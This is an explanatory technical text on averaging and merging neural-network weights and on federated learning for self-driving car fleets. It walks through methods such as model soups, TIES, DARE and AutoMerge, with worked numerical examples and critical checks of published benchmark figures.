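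The result also depends on the training settings. With weaker weight decay, the pull towards zero that many training programs apply to the weights, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The experiments cover only small image collections and fairly simple networks. Widening a network also adds many weights, because the number between two layers grows with the width of both. A network 32 times as wide has roughly 1,000 times as many weights, which is hard to justify for a computer in a car.

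A different approach is to prevent the problem by fixing some of each unit's weights before training, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* recounts that separately trained networks of this type can connect without any alignment. For cars, the developers of both networks would have to agree on the fixed weights before either started training.

### Copies with a common ancestor

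Developers can avoid most of the matching problem by starting from the same trained network. In an experiment called spawning, researchers briefly train one network, copy it, and train the two copies separately on the same dataset, with the examples in different random orders. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* that, for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about five passes through CIFAR-10 before the split are enough to keep the loss nearly constant along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. This is typically not true of two networks trained separately from the start.

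The likely reason is that a unit that starts responding to vertical edges, for example, before the split keeps its position in both copies. Further training changes its weights but seldom makes it swap positions with another unit. Zhou and colleagues also found that, in almost every layer of the averaged networks, the internal values were close to the average of the two copies' values, apart from a scaling factor. Averaging therefore preserves much of what each layer computes, as well as the final accuracy.

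The best-known practical use of weight averaging is *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a pre-trained image network, 72 times on ImageNet with different settings. Developers normally keep only the best version, which in this case had an accuracy of 80.38 percent. Averaging all 72 versions gave 79.97 percent. The researchers then built a "greedy soup" by adding versions to the average one at a time, in order of accuracy, and keeping each one only if accuracy on separate validation images did not fall. This average reached 81.03 percent.

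The gain was larger on five other test sets with unusual images, such as drawings or objects seen from odd angles. The best single version scored 47.83 percent on these, the average of all 72 scored 51.45 percent and the greedy soup scored 50.75 percent. An ensemble of the fine-tuned versions did about as well as the greedy soup on both measures, but it has to run every member for each picture, while a soup needs no more computation than one network. That is a considerable advantage for a car with a fixed computer and a deadline of a tenth of a second.

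Averaging can fail even when networks share a common ancestor. Wortsman and colleagues warn that fine-tuning with a high learning rate can move a copy into a different basin, and the greedy procedure is partly meant to leave such copies out. *Git Re-Basin* cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which some fine-tuned copies of one network did not connect. In the main soup experiments, all 72 versions had learned the same task in different ways, so the results provide little evidence about combining two different skills.

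Two versions of AutoE2E could be a favourable case for averaging. Suppose one team fine-tunes it for Norwegian winters and another for streets with trams, and both keep the camera pathway fixed, as the working group did. All but about 1.4 million of the weights would be identical in both versions, so averaging would not change them. Only the remaining weights could make averaging fail, and their units would probably still be in the same order because both versions started from the same weights. Systems that repeatedly average updates from many vehicles use the same effect by sending every vehicle the same starting weights.

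### Units that learned different things

Putting the units in a shared order removes one obstacle, but the units may also have learned different things, which reordering cannot fix. Network A has hidden weights 1 and −1, and a new network, D, has hidden weights 1 and 1. With output weights of 1, D returns twice x for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. Its two units are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. The average of A and D has hidden weights 1 and 0, so it loses A's response to negative numbers and half of D's response to positive ones. For x = −3 it returns 0, although A returns 3, and for x = 3 it returns 3, although D returns 6.

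In real networks, the outcome depends on how much the two have in common. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, between two networks. One received 20 percent of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80 percent from the rest, and the other received the reverse. After weight matching, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full test set than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on all the data. Both original networks had been trained on every class, so many of the units in each probably had a counterpart in the other.

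Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, merged networks that had no classes in common. They merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on items of clothing, and networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In every setting, weight matching gave lower accuracy than averaging without it. A plausible explanation is that weight matching pairs units whose weights look alike even when their functions are unrelated, and averaging then damages both.

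The three researchers therefore looked for an order of units with the opposite purpose, in which each network's internal values produce as little response as possible in the other's next layer, as in the four-unit example. Their method then adds the two sets of weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking output. For two ResNet-20 networks at 16 times normal width, each trained on half the classes, the merged network correctly classified 83.25 percent of the images from both halves, compared with 79.51 percent for the ensemble and 65.31 percent for an earlier merging method. For two VGG-11 networks trained on the same data, the method preserved the full accuracy of about 87 percent without extra width, while plain averaging gave 61 percent.

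This is the best evidence so far that two networks with different knowledge can share one set of weights without further training, but the test was lenient in a way that matters for driving, because the merged network had five outputs for ten classes, so an aeroplane and a dog counted as the same answer. The merged network also imitates an ensemble, which is a questionable model for a planner. If one network would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average of their paths leads straight into it.

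Networks from different carmakers are much harder to average than those in any of these experiments. All the methods described here pair units in corresponding layers, and Li and Shen state that their method mainly covers models with compatible architectures and dimensions. The systems that Tesla and Waymo describe differ in their sensors, intermediate results and division of work between parts. If one network has a layer of 512 units where the other has 768, or no such layer, their weights cannot be averaged position by position. Two companies that wanted to combine their cars' skills would have to pool recordings or use distillation.

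## What happens when separately trained driving networks are merged?

Unlike two rival carmakers, a single company can easily have two driving networks of the same design. It might train one on city streets and another on country roads, perhaps because privacy rules prevent recordings from leaving the region where they were made. Merging the networks is appealing because it avoids another round of training. The first results from merging driving models are mixed.

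### Training as an addition

Most merging methods work on the changes that training made to the weights. Let Θ₀ be a network's weights before fine-tuning and Θ_A its weights afterwards. The task vector is the difference between them, weight by weight:

τ_A = Θ_A − Θ₀

Task arithmetic, a method by Ilharco and colleagues, adds the task vectors of two fine-tuned copies, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to the original weights:

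Θ_merged = Θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = 1, the merged network contains both changes in full, and with λ = ½, it is the average of A and B.

If city and countryside training changed different weights, an engineer could add both changes in full. When both change the same weight, merging can erase most of what each training run did to it, which researchers call interference. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, city training raises it to 0.80, and countryside training lowers it to 0.30. The changes, +0.30 and −0.20, average +0.05, so the merged weight is 0.55, close to where it started.

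Two well-known methods try to reduce interference before adding the task vectors. TIES, by Yadav and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps is the density.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and discards the others.

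In the example, the total is +0.10, so TIES keeps the city's +0.30 and discards the countryside's −0.20.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets randomly chosen weight changes to zero and divides the rest by the density, the fraction of changes kept, so the expected change stays the same. Engineers then merge the thinned task vectors by averaging or with TIES. When two networks are merged at a density of 0.65, both changes to a given weight survive in 42 percent of cases and still interfere with each other. At a density of 0.1, this happens in only 1 percent of cases, so DARE works best on networks that can do without most of their changes.

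| Method | Calculation | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 + ½(0.30 − 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.60 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.50 + 0.30 | 0.80 |
| DARE and averaging, both changes survive | 0.50 + ½(0.46 − 0.31) | 0.58 |
| DARE and averaging, only the city's change survives | 0.50 + ½(0.46) | 0.73 |

### Merging a city driver with a country driver

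In *AUTOMERGE*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried these methods on InterFuser, a driving model for the CARLA simulator. *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) introduced InterFuser, which combines several camera views with other sensor data and produces readable intermediate results. A separate safety controller uses these results to restrict the car's actions.

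Lu and colleagues found no suitable published pair of specialised driving models, so they made their own. They divided a CARLA dataset of more than 40 million annotated images from eight simulated towns into city and countryside scenes, and trained one InterFuser model on each set. They then merged the two models and tested every version in closed loop on city and countryside routes. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines the share of each route that the car completes with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

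| Version | City score | Countryside score |
|---|---|---|
| City model | 79.60 | 28.43 |
| Countryside model | 25.39 | 42.07 |
| Plain average | 37.45 | 59.87 |
| Task arithmetic | 37.66 | 57.66 |
| TIES | 63.37 | 33.24 |
| DARE and averaging | 37.43 | 65.09 |
| DARE and TIES | 59.73 | 38.92 |

Each specialist did badly on the other's routes. On both types of route, all five merged networks did better than the specialist trained on the other type, so merging transferred some driving ability. But none of them was good at both. The plain average completed 85 percent of its countryside routes but only 50 percent of its city routes, compared with 88 percent for the city model. The network merged with TIES kept most of the city driving ability but little of the countryside driving ability.

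Plain averaging and task arithmetic scored almost the same because Lu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.5, which makes the two formulas identical. They took this value from work on language models. In a later sweep, task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.9 preserved 92 percent of the specialists' performance on average, and the gap between the two domains was only 8 percentage points. Some of the poor results in the table therefore reflect a badly chosen setting. TIES was harder to tune. Its best settings for the city and for the countryside were far apart, and at a density of 0.5 it kept less than 7 percent of either skill.

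### Why the same methods did better on language models

Lu and colleagues also merged two versions of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights. One version specialised in programming and the other in following instructions. On a set of Python tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, the programming version solved 51.4 percent and the instruction version 28.7 percent. The merged model, produced by task arithmetic, solved 45.1 percent. It scored 43.7 percent on biology questions, almost the same as the instruction version's 43.8, and explained Java code better than either original.

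Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of layer in each network. Llama 2 is a transformer throughout, whereas InterFuser starts with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across a picture to detect local patterns. They argue that convolutional layers need nearly all their weights. Averaging damages these layers because the two networks' changes often have opposite signs, and TIES and DARE damage them by pruning (setting numbers to zero). At the density of 0.65 used in the comparison, pruning zeroed more than 35 percent of the weights in the convolutional part. They report that pruning in the transformer part mostly affected weights that were already zero.

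A merged image classifier that also mixes convolutional and transformer layers gave in-between results, which fits this account. Plain averaging preserved about 80 percent of each original's accuracy. But the comparison with Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of layer type, because the language model is also far larger, and its two versions had learned different tasks and descended from the same trained model.

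Lu and colleagues do not state whether the two InterFusers also shared a starting point. They probably did, since averaging two networks that started from different random weights is unlikely to produce one that completes 85 percent of its countryside routes. However, the description of the pruning leaves unclear how the merging program used that starting point. In TIES and DARE, zeroing a change returns the weight to its value before fine-tuning. If the program instead set the weights themselves to zero, as the description suggests, it did far more damage, and the harm to the convolutional layers would be weak evidence about either method. The wording may be loose, but TIES collapsed at a density of 0.5, as one would expect if the weights were zeroed.

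### Searching for a recipe block by block

Lu and colleagues' AutoMerge method divides the network into blocks and looks for a suitable way to merge each one. It finds the boundaries by running the network once and detecting where the internal data changes shape, for instance where a grid of picture values becomes a list. For each pair of matching blocks, it can choose any of the five methods and set a coefficient and a density.

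Testing every combination in the simulator would take too long, so the program scores each candidate on recorded validation data from both domains. It divides the specialist's loss by the merged network's loss, which gives a ratio R for each domain. A ratio of 1 means the merged network does as well as the specialist. The program then looks for the recipe with the highest harmonic mean:

F = 2 · R_city · R_country / (R_city + R_country)

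The harmonic mean gives unbalanced ratios a lower score. Ratios of 1 and 0.2 average 0.6, but their harmonic mean is only 0.33. The program first tries 20 widely spread recipes, then trains a second, simpler model to predict which others might score well. It tests one of those, updates its predictions, and repeats the cycle up to 200 times.

| Version | City score | Countryside score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
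| AutoMerge | 89.51 | 47.83 | 6.34 |
| The same search without blocks | 70.81 | 42.07 | – |
| City model fine-tuned on countryside data | 89.25 | 48.78 | 10.60 |

The merged network outperformed both specialist networks on their own routes and nearly matched fine-tuning. Merging took 40 percent less time than fine-tuning and used 1.46 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 21.85. Results from the version without blocks support the idea that different parts of a driving network need different treatment, whatever the reason.

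AutoMerge does no further training, but it needs validation recordings from both domains. This weakens Lu and colleagues' case for it, which is that privacy rules may prevent developers from pooling data from different countries. A company could avoid pooling the recordings by sending each candidate network to both countries and collecting only the loss values, but it would have to do so about 200 times.

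### Checking the AutoMerge scores

Some of the published figures cannot be right as they stand. For city routes, Lu and colleagues give an average infraction penalty of 1.09 for AutoMerge and 1.06 for the fine-tuned model. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the penalty as a number that starts at 1.0 and falls with every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the formula, in which p_j is the factor for one type of infraction and n_j is how often it happened:

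P = ∏ p_jⁿʲ

A perfect drive scores 1.0, so no average can be higher. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still uses 1.0 as the starting value. Lu and colleagues say their metrics are the ones the simulator reports and mention no change to them.

The driving scores of 89.51 and 89.25 are possible, because the two models completed 96.00 and 95.34 percent of their city routes and a valid penalty can only lower the scores below those figures. The scores may be correct if the two penalties are misprints, but if the evaluation program really computed penalties above 1.0, it may have inflated the scores too.

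In the countryside results, AutoMerge got a higher driving score than the countryside model, even though it completed less of its routes (59.99 percent against 75.68) and had a slightly worse penalty (0.65 against 0.69). This can happen because CARLA scores each route separately and then averages the scores. For AutoMerge to score higher, its infractions would have to occur mainly on routes it barely completed.

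The text also contains discrepancies. Lu and colleagues claim that AutoMerge outperforms every other merging method in both domains, but three of the five have higher countryside scores. In the sweep of settings, DARE preserved almost nothing at most densities between 0.5 and 0.8, yet in the main comparison it has the best countryside score, at a density of 0.65. The merged image classifier's accuracy on inanimate objects is 34.71 percent in one table and 29.80 percent in another.

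Even if the scores are correct, the countryside model was a weak baseline. It scored 42.07 on its own routes, lower than three simple merges that took half their changes from city driving. The city model may not have been fully trained either. Further training on countryside data alone raised its city score from 79.60 to 89.25, although a network usually loses some of its earlier ability when trained on new data. The paper does not include the most useful comparison, a single InterFuser trained on both sets of data together.

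The experiment therefore shows that simple merging can transfer some driving ability within one simulator and one network design. The claim that a careful search makes merging as good as fine-tuning needs to be tested again with corrected metrics and stronger specialist networks.

### Giving each skill its own weights

Interference would matter less if the two training runs had changed different weights. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) arrange this before merging. Most of their experiments concern small robots that move through crowds. The robot's network has to predict where people will walk and plan the robot's path, and both skills use the same early layers.

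The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of a trained network for each skill and compared the task vectors. Among the largest 10 percent of changes in each, 8 percent of the weights that either skill used were common to both. Among the largest 50 percent, the overlap was 39 percent. Two randomly chosen halves of a network would overlap by 33 percent on this measure, so these figures are less striking than they seem. In a better test, the researchers forced the two skills to share weights. Raising the overlap from zero to 30 percent increased the planning error by 14 percent and the prediction error by 10 percent.

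Disjoint parameter training avoids this overlap by reserving weights for each skill:

1. The program calculates how strongly the loss for one skill depends on each weight.
2. It reserves the unclaimed weights with the largest values for that skill, and trains only the weights that the skill now owns.
3. It does the same for the other skill, and continues to alternate.
4. Halfway through training it stops assigning weights, and each skill continues to train on the ones it has.

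The researchers then use a step they call sparse merging, in which they keep only the largest 1 percent of the changes in each task vector and add both vectors to the original network. The table gives the average distance in metres between the network's paths and the real ones on JRDB, a dataset of real indoor and outdoor scenes. Separately fine-tuned specialists had errors of 0.40 metres for planning and 0.50 metres for prediction.

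| Merging method | Planning error, ordinary training | Planning error, disjoint training | Prediction error, ordinary training | Prediction error, disjoint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| TIES | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Sparse merging | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Disjoint training helped all three methods. With sparse merging, it brought the planning error almost down to the specialist's. Further training on both skills together, using the weights the merge had left inactive, reduced the errors to 0.36 and 0.51 metres.

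The advantage of disjoint training over ordinary training seems to depend on the amount of training data. On 15 percent of JTA, a large synthetic dataset of pedestrians, disjoint training cut the planning error after sparse merging from 1.97 to 1.03 metres. On the full dataset, it cut the error only from 0.99 to 0.92 metres.

Seo and colleagues also ran one test with a simulated car, using the end-to-end driving model HiP-AD and treating perception and planning as the two skills. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA, the share of its routes that the car completed rose from 90.56 to 95.95 percent, but the driving score rose only from 85.90 to 86.57. In open loop, the error three seconds ahead fell from 1.74 to 1.55 metres, while the average collision rate stayed at 0.16 percent. The researchers did not merge HiP-AD after ordinary fine-tuning, so this test cannot show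 how much of the gain came from keeping the weights separate.

For a carmaker, the main drawback is that the method must be in place before fine-tuning starts. Both training runs must start from the same network and keep exchanging information about which weights each has reserved. A company with two finished networks, such as Lu and colleagues' city and countryside models, would have to fine-tune them again.

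### Merging a driving model with its own parent

A driving network can also be merged with the general model it came from. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this at NVIDIA in *CoLT-Drive* to stop a model from losing general knowledge as it learned to drive. They used Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about two billion weights that takes in pictures and text. Its general knowledge is useful on the road because a driving dataset may contain few examples of fallen ladders or overturned forklifts.

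The model receives a picture from the front camera, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. It outputs one action for speed, such as "slow down", and one for position, such as "keep lane". Tang and colleagues tested it on ordinary driving scenes and on CoLT-Drive, a set of 3,536 pictures made by using an image generator to add unusual objects to 29 real scenes. Some of the objects are harmless. For example, the car should swerve for an upright box but not for a flat piece of cardboard.

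Fine-tuning on about 200,000 driving samples raised the share of correct answers in ordinary scenes from 12.4 to 58.3 percent. On the unusual objects, it reduced the share from 50.3 to 32.4 percent. The researchers then combined the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ_D by spherical interpolation, or SLERP, which follows an arc between two lists of numbers instead of a straight line:

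θ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_D

Here Ω is the angle between the two lists, and α sets how far to move towards the fine-tuned model. Tang and colleagues chose α = 0.08. If the angle is small, the result is nearly the original model plus 8 percent of the task vector. There is only one task vector, so no second set of changes can cancel it.

| Model | Ordinary scenes | Unusual objects | Driving-exam questions |
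|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% | 50.3% | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.3% | 32.4% | 74.1% |
| Merged | 55.9% | 53.0% | 75.2% |
| Merged, with added adapters | 52.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% |

Moving 8 percent of the way to the fine-tuned model gained 95 percent of the improvement in ordinary scenes, without the loss on unusual objects. The merge preserved knowledge in text form less well. On 1,292 questions from American driving exams, the merged model recovered only about a fifth of what fine-tuning had lost.

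Most of the remaining improvement came from adapters, small sets of extra weights that the researchers trained while keeping the merged network fixed. The network has six adapters at each of 70 places, and a small routing component sets how much each one contributes. Together they add less than 1 percent to the number of weights.

The adapters also made the model more likely to brake, and it answered "slow down" for 84.7 percent of the unusual-object pictures. This raised accuracy on people and animals from 44.0 percent after the merge to 82.5 percent with the adapters. Accuracy on solid objects such as ladders and shopping carts fell from 33.7 to 22.2 percent, below the original model's 30.0 percent, largely because the model chose the wrong sideways movement.

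The four versions ranked in the same order on 75 real photographs of unusual situations, where the merged model scored 52.0 percent and the version with adapters scored 61.3 percent. Tang and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of safety on the road. The model answers a question about a single picture, so it never carries out the manoeuvre or responds to what happens next. Lu and colleagues and Seo and colleagues had their merged networks control a car, but only in simulation. None of the three papers reports testing a merged network in a real car.

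## How do fleets pool what their cars have learned?

Lu and colleagues merged their city and country driving networks after both had finished training. A company with a fleet can avoid merging by collecting recordings from many cars, training one network on all of them, and sending the new weights to every car. In the main alternative, federated learning, each car keeps its recordings, trains its own copy of the network, and sends the weights to a server, which averages them.

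### From a near miss to a software release

Waymo, Tesla and comma.ai all describe central training. Xu and colleagues set out the steps between a car and a release in more detail, partly from public accounts of industrial practice and partly as their own recommendation:

1. Software in the car records selected events, such as emergency braking, a sharp turn or a close encounter.
2. The car checks the recording's timing and calibration, compresses it, removes personal details as far as it can, and uploads the most important material first.
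3. A data centre trains a candidate network, and engineers note which data and settings produced it.
4. The candidate has to pass tests on stored scenes before it goes into any car.
5. The company releases it to a small part of the fleet or a single region and extends the release in stages. If a safety measure crosses a preset limit, the cars go back to the previous version.

The first step is necessary because a car produces far more data than it can send. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) estimates that an autonomous car's sensors produce 20 to 40 terabytes a day, and that a 5G link can carry perhaps 4 megabits per second for each vehicle. At that speed, a car could send 43 gigabytes a day, or about 0.2 percent of 20 terabytes. The link speed looks pessimistic, but even a link 100 times as fast would carry only about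 a fifth of the data.

Xu and colleagues suggest choosing which scenes to keep by scoring each one with a weighted sum of its risk, the network's uncertainty about it, and its rarity in the existing training data. The scores change over time, so once the network handles roadworks with little uncertainty, another recording of roadworks scores lower.

Central training avoids the problems of merging because there is only one network. At each step, the computer calculates the loss on a mixture of city and country recordings and adjusts a single set of weights. If a change helps in the city but hurts in the country, the loss includes both effects, and nobody has to match units or reconcile opposite changes afterwards.

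Pooling recordings raises privacy concerns, because they can show faces, number plates and the places a customer visits. Training also takes a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues list research models that needed between 8 and 32 graphics processors, and these projects are much smaller than a commercial fleet's. Retraining can change any weight, so a release meant to improve one kind of junction also needs testing on everything else.

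### Why training on new data alone damages old skills

A company could use less computing power by training only on the newest recordings, or by letting each car train on its own. But both lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it is trained on new data.

A planner with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It decides how hard to brake, in m/s², when the car ahead slows down:

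braking = w₁ · (car ahead slowing) + w₂ · (ice)

Each input is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The car should brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road and at 2 m/s² on ice.

| Training data | w₁ | w₂ | Braking on dry road | Braking on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dry roads, then ice only | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dry roads and ice together | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

After training on dry roads, the planner brakes too hard on ice. If it then trains on ice alone, both inputs are 1 in every example, so the training rule lowers both weights by the same amount until the error is gone. The planner now brakes correctly on ice but too weakly on dry roads. The loss did not measure this new error because the training data contained no dry roads. Training on both kinds of road finds a pair of weights that suits both conditions.

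In a real network, millions of weights each serve several skills, as w₁ does here. The same effect appeared when fine-tuning NVIDIA's driving model on driving data made it worse at handling unusual objects.

The usual remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training data. Xu and colleagues recommend replay, distillation and penalties on large changes for adapting a network to a new region. Replay protects only the skills that the stored examples exercise, and the company has to keep those examples, including any personal information in them. Retraining on the whole archive is the most thorough and most expensive form of replay.

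### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard method of federated learning, federated averaging, in 2016. If car k has n_k training examples and all the participating cars together have n, the server computes

Θ_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · Θ_k

where Θ_k is the complete set of weights from car k. A car with twice as many examples therefore counts twice as much.

Suppose three cars take part in a round, with 600, 300 and 100 examples. The server sends all three the same network, in which one weight is 0.50. Each car trains its copy on its own recordings, and the weight ends up at 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80. The cars send back their weights and example counts, and the server calculates 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.56. It does the same for every other weight, sends the result out, and the next round begins.

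Cars can also send only the changes, here +0.10, −0.10 and +0.30, as in *FedVisual* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The server adds the weighted average of the changes, 0.06, to the old value and again gets 0.56. These changes are the same thing as task vectors, so each round of federated averaging is a small merge, and a full training run includes dozens of these merges.

Averaging works here for the same reason as in the spawning experiments. Every car starts each round from identical weights and trains only briefly, so the units probably stay in the same order in all the cars.

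If each car takes only one training step, using all its examples, nothing at all is lost. The fleet's loss L is the average of the cars' losses L_k, weighted by their data, and the same is true of the rates of change that the training rule uses:

Σ_k (n_k / n) · (Θ − η∇L_k) = Θ − η∇L

The right-hand side is one step of central training on the pooled recordings. But taking one step per round would require an enormous number of rounds, so in practice each car takes many steps before it sends anything. The two methods then no longer give the same result.

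### City cars and country cars

Between rounds, each car's network adapts to that car's surroundings. *FedDSR* (Kou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one vehicle that meets many pedestrians and traffic lights in a city and another that drives mostly on open country roads. The two networks' weights move in different directions, which researchers call client drift.

In the braking example, two cars have equal amounts of data, and both start with weights of 4 and 0. One drives only on dry roads, and its weights don't change. The other drives only on ice, and its weights change to 3 and −1. Averaging the two sets gives 3.5 and −0.5, which produces braking of 3.5 m/s² on dry roads and 3 m/s² on ice, both wrong. Further rounds help because there is a set of weights that works for both cars, but it takes 15 rounds to bring both answers within 0.1 of the right value.

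For the general case, Kou and colleagues use an upper limit on the error that drift adds:

drift ≤ c · E² · (‖∇L‖² + H)

Here c is a constant, E is the number of passes each car makes through its data per round, and ∇L is the direction of change for the whole fleet. H measures how much each car's own direction differs from ∇L. Because E is squared, doubling the number of local passes can quadruple the drift. Fewer passes reduce the drift, but the fleet then needs more rounds and more communication.

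Zhang and colleagues, who filmed crossings, highways and main roads in Helsinki, point out that cars differ in their cameras and computers as well as in the roads they use. Dashboard cameras, for example, range from 480-line to 4K resolution. The researchers divide the city into zones, each with its own network, and use a learned selection program to decide which cars' weights enter the average. In simulations with the Helsinki videos, this improved performance by up to 3.2 percent over earlier methods. However, the task was finding parking spaces, and by using a separate network for each zone, the researchers give up the aim of a single network with every car's experience.

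### What a round costs

AutoE2E has about 80 million weights, which take up 160 megabytes at two bytes each. In every round, each participating car has to download that much data and then upload the same amount. At 4 megabits per second, the upload takes a little over five minutes. Over 70 rounds, 1,000 cars would upload a total of 11 terabytes.

That is very little compared with raw sensor data, a comparison Cherukuri and colleagues use to argue for federated learning. But fleets that train centrally don't upload all their sensor data. The same researchers put a camera's output at 20 to 60 megabits per second, so 160 megabytes equals 21 to 64 seconds of video from one camera. A car that has seen only one interesting event might do better to send the recording.

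Updates are smaller if training leaves most of the network fixed. AutoE2E's training changed only 1.45 million weights, which would fit in 2.9 megabytes. A driving model with two billion weights would need 4 gigabytes per round if all of them changed.

The car's computer is probably a bigger obstacle than the radio link. Cherukuri and colleagues trained object detectors on high-resolution pictures, using a data-centre graphics card. Training in batches of 32 pictures used 51 to 67 gigabytes of memory. Batches of 4 used 8 to 11 gigabytes but made the detectors less accurate on BDD100K, a varied set of road pictures. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) note that a vehicle may have less than 12 gigabytes available, and cite measurements in which training on mobile devices was up to 160 times slower than on a server.

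Training also requires correct answers. A planner can use the human driver's path as the correct answer, but a robotaxi has no human driver to imitate. Networks that recognise objects usually need labels made by people, and nobody labels pictures inside a customer's car. Most of the experiments below use datasets that come with labels, so they avoid this problem.

### Experiments with federated driving networks

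| Experiment | Task | Tested on | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherukuri and colleagues | finding objects | recorded pictures | central training | 61.4 → 61.5 |
| FedDSR | labelling every pixel | recorded and synthetic pictures | federated averaging | 47.9 → 50.5 |
| FedEMA | labelling every pixel | recorded pictures | FedProx, another federated method | 48.4 → 51.6 (corrected) |
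| FLAD | recognising traffic lights | simulated driving data | the same network before federated training | 79.9 → 92.7 |

All the results are percentages, but they measure different things, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

Cherukuri and colleagues provide the only comparison with central training. Their best detector, YOLOv8, did about equally well either way on BDD100K, and federated averaging was ahead on two other datasets. But the comparison favours federated training, which made 30 passes through the data (three in each of ten rounds) while central training made ten. The split between cars was also mild. The eight simulated cars had very different amounts of data, but the ratio of cars to pedestrians in that data was close to eight to one for all of them, so their data differed less than data from city and country roads would. When the server used each car's weights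 as they arrived instead of waiting for all of them, accuracy on BDD100K fell to 45.7 percent.

FedDSR tries to limit drift by guiding the network's intermediate layers as well as its output. One addition to the loss trains these layers to predict the correct labels themselves, and another discourages overconfident internal values. Kou and colleagues tested this by having the network label every pixel in a picture as road, pedestrian, car and so on. They scored each class by dividing the overlap between the network's answer and the correct answer by the total area the two cover, then averaged the scores over the classes.

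The advertised gain of 8.93 percent is a relative figure from synthetic pictures, where the score rose from 26.65 to 29.03. On real street pictures from the Cityscapes dataset, the table's figures are for the DeepLabv3+ network. Another network, TopFormer, gained only 0.04 points. Kou and colleagues also added their method to 12 federated training configurations, and it improved 9. They report the drop from 90 training rounds to 70 as a 28.57 percent saving, but it is 22 percent of the original 90. They do not state how many vehicles they simulated or how they divided the pictures among them, so the strength of the drift in their tests is unknown.

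The same group addressed forgetting. Kou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEMA*, point out that the server overwrites every car's network in each round, so older abilities can disappear as the cars' data changes. Their server therefore keeps a running average of past networks:

Θ_kept = β · Θ_kept,previous + (1 − β) · Θ_new

With β = ⅓, the newest average counts for two thirds, the one before it for two ninths, and so on. This preserves some of the old weights without storing old recordings but, unlike replay, it cannot check old skills directly.

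In FedEMA's published Cityscapes results for DeepLabv3+, every method's overlap score is higher than its F1 score, another accuracy measure, which is mathematically impossible. The two columns are probably swapped. If so, the overlap score rises from 48.41 with FedProx to 51.60 with FedEMA, rather than from 56.59 to 60.62. With TopFormer, FedEMA's advantage nearly disappeared here too. The main tables omit plain federated averaging, which beat FedProx by 6.5 points in the FedDSR experiments. They also do not compare accuracy on older conditions before and after training on newer ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about forgetting.

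Of these experiments, only FLAD tested driving. Xiang and colleagues divided data from the CARLA simulator among 50 virtual vehicles by simulated town, and five vehicles took part in each round. The vehicles trained only the vision encoder, the part that processes camera and laser data. A language model on a roadside server turned the encoder's output into a path.

The encoder had already been trained centrally, and further federated training raised its accuracy on traffic lights from 79.9 to 92.66 percent. In closed loop, the federated encoder and a specialised language model together improved the driving score by 16 percent. Xiang and colleagues attribute the better perception to adaptation to particular towns. They do not compare federated training with central fine-tuning on the same data, so extra training alone might explain the gain. They also found that the choice of language model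 mattered more than the encoder.

The best version still completed only 30.8 percent of its routes. Its reported driving score of 30 is hard to reconcile with its infraction score of 0.38, because the driving score is completion multiplied by the infraction score, and 30.8 × 0.38 is 11.7. Averaging over routes could produce both numbers only if nearly all the infractions happened on routes the car had barely started.

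None of the four experiments trained a network in cars on the road. Xiang and colleagues did use small Jetson computers of the kind found in robots, but they used them to measure training speed and recovery from lost connections.

### Do carmakers use federated learning?

No carmaker appears to have publicly documented training its production driving model by federated averaging. The closest to an exception is the Chinese carmaker XPeng, to which Xu and colleagues attribute "federated learning and asynchronous updates" in a table of industrial practice. They compiled the table from public sources and call its entries indicative. The table also mentions "cross-region data federation", and their diagram of continuous training uses "federated" for cloud training on uploaded driving events, so the XPeng entry may refer to pooled recordings.

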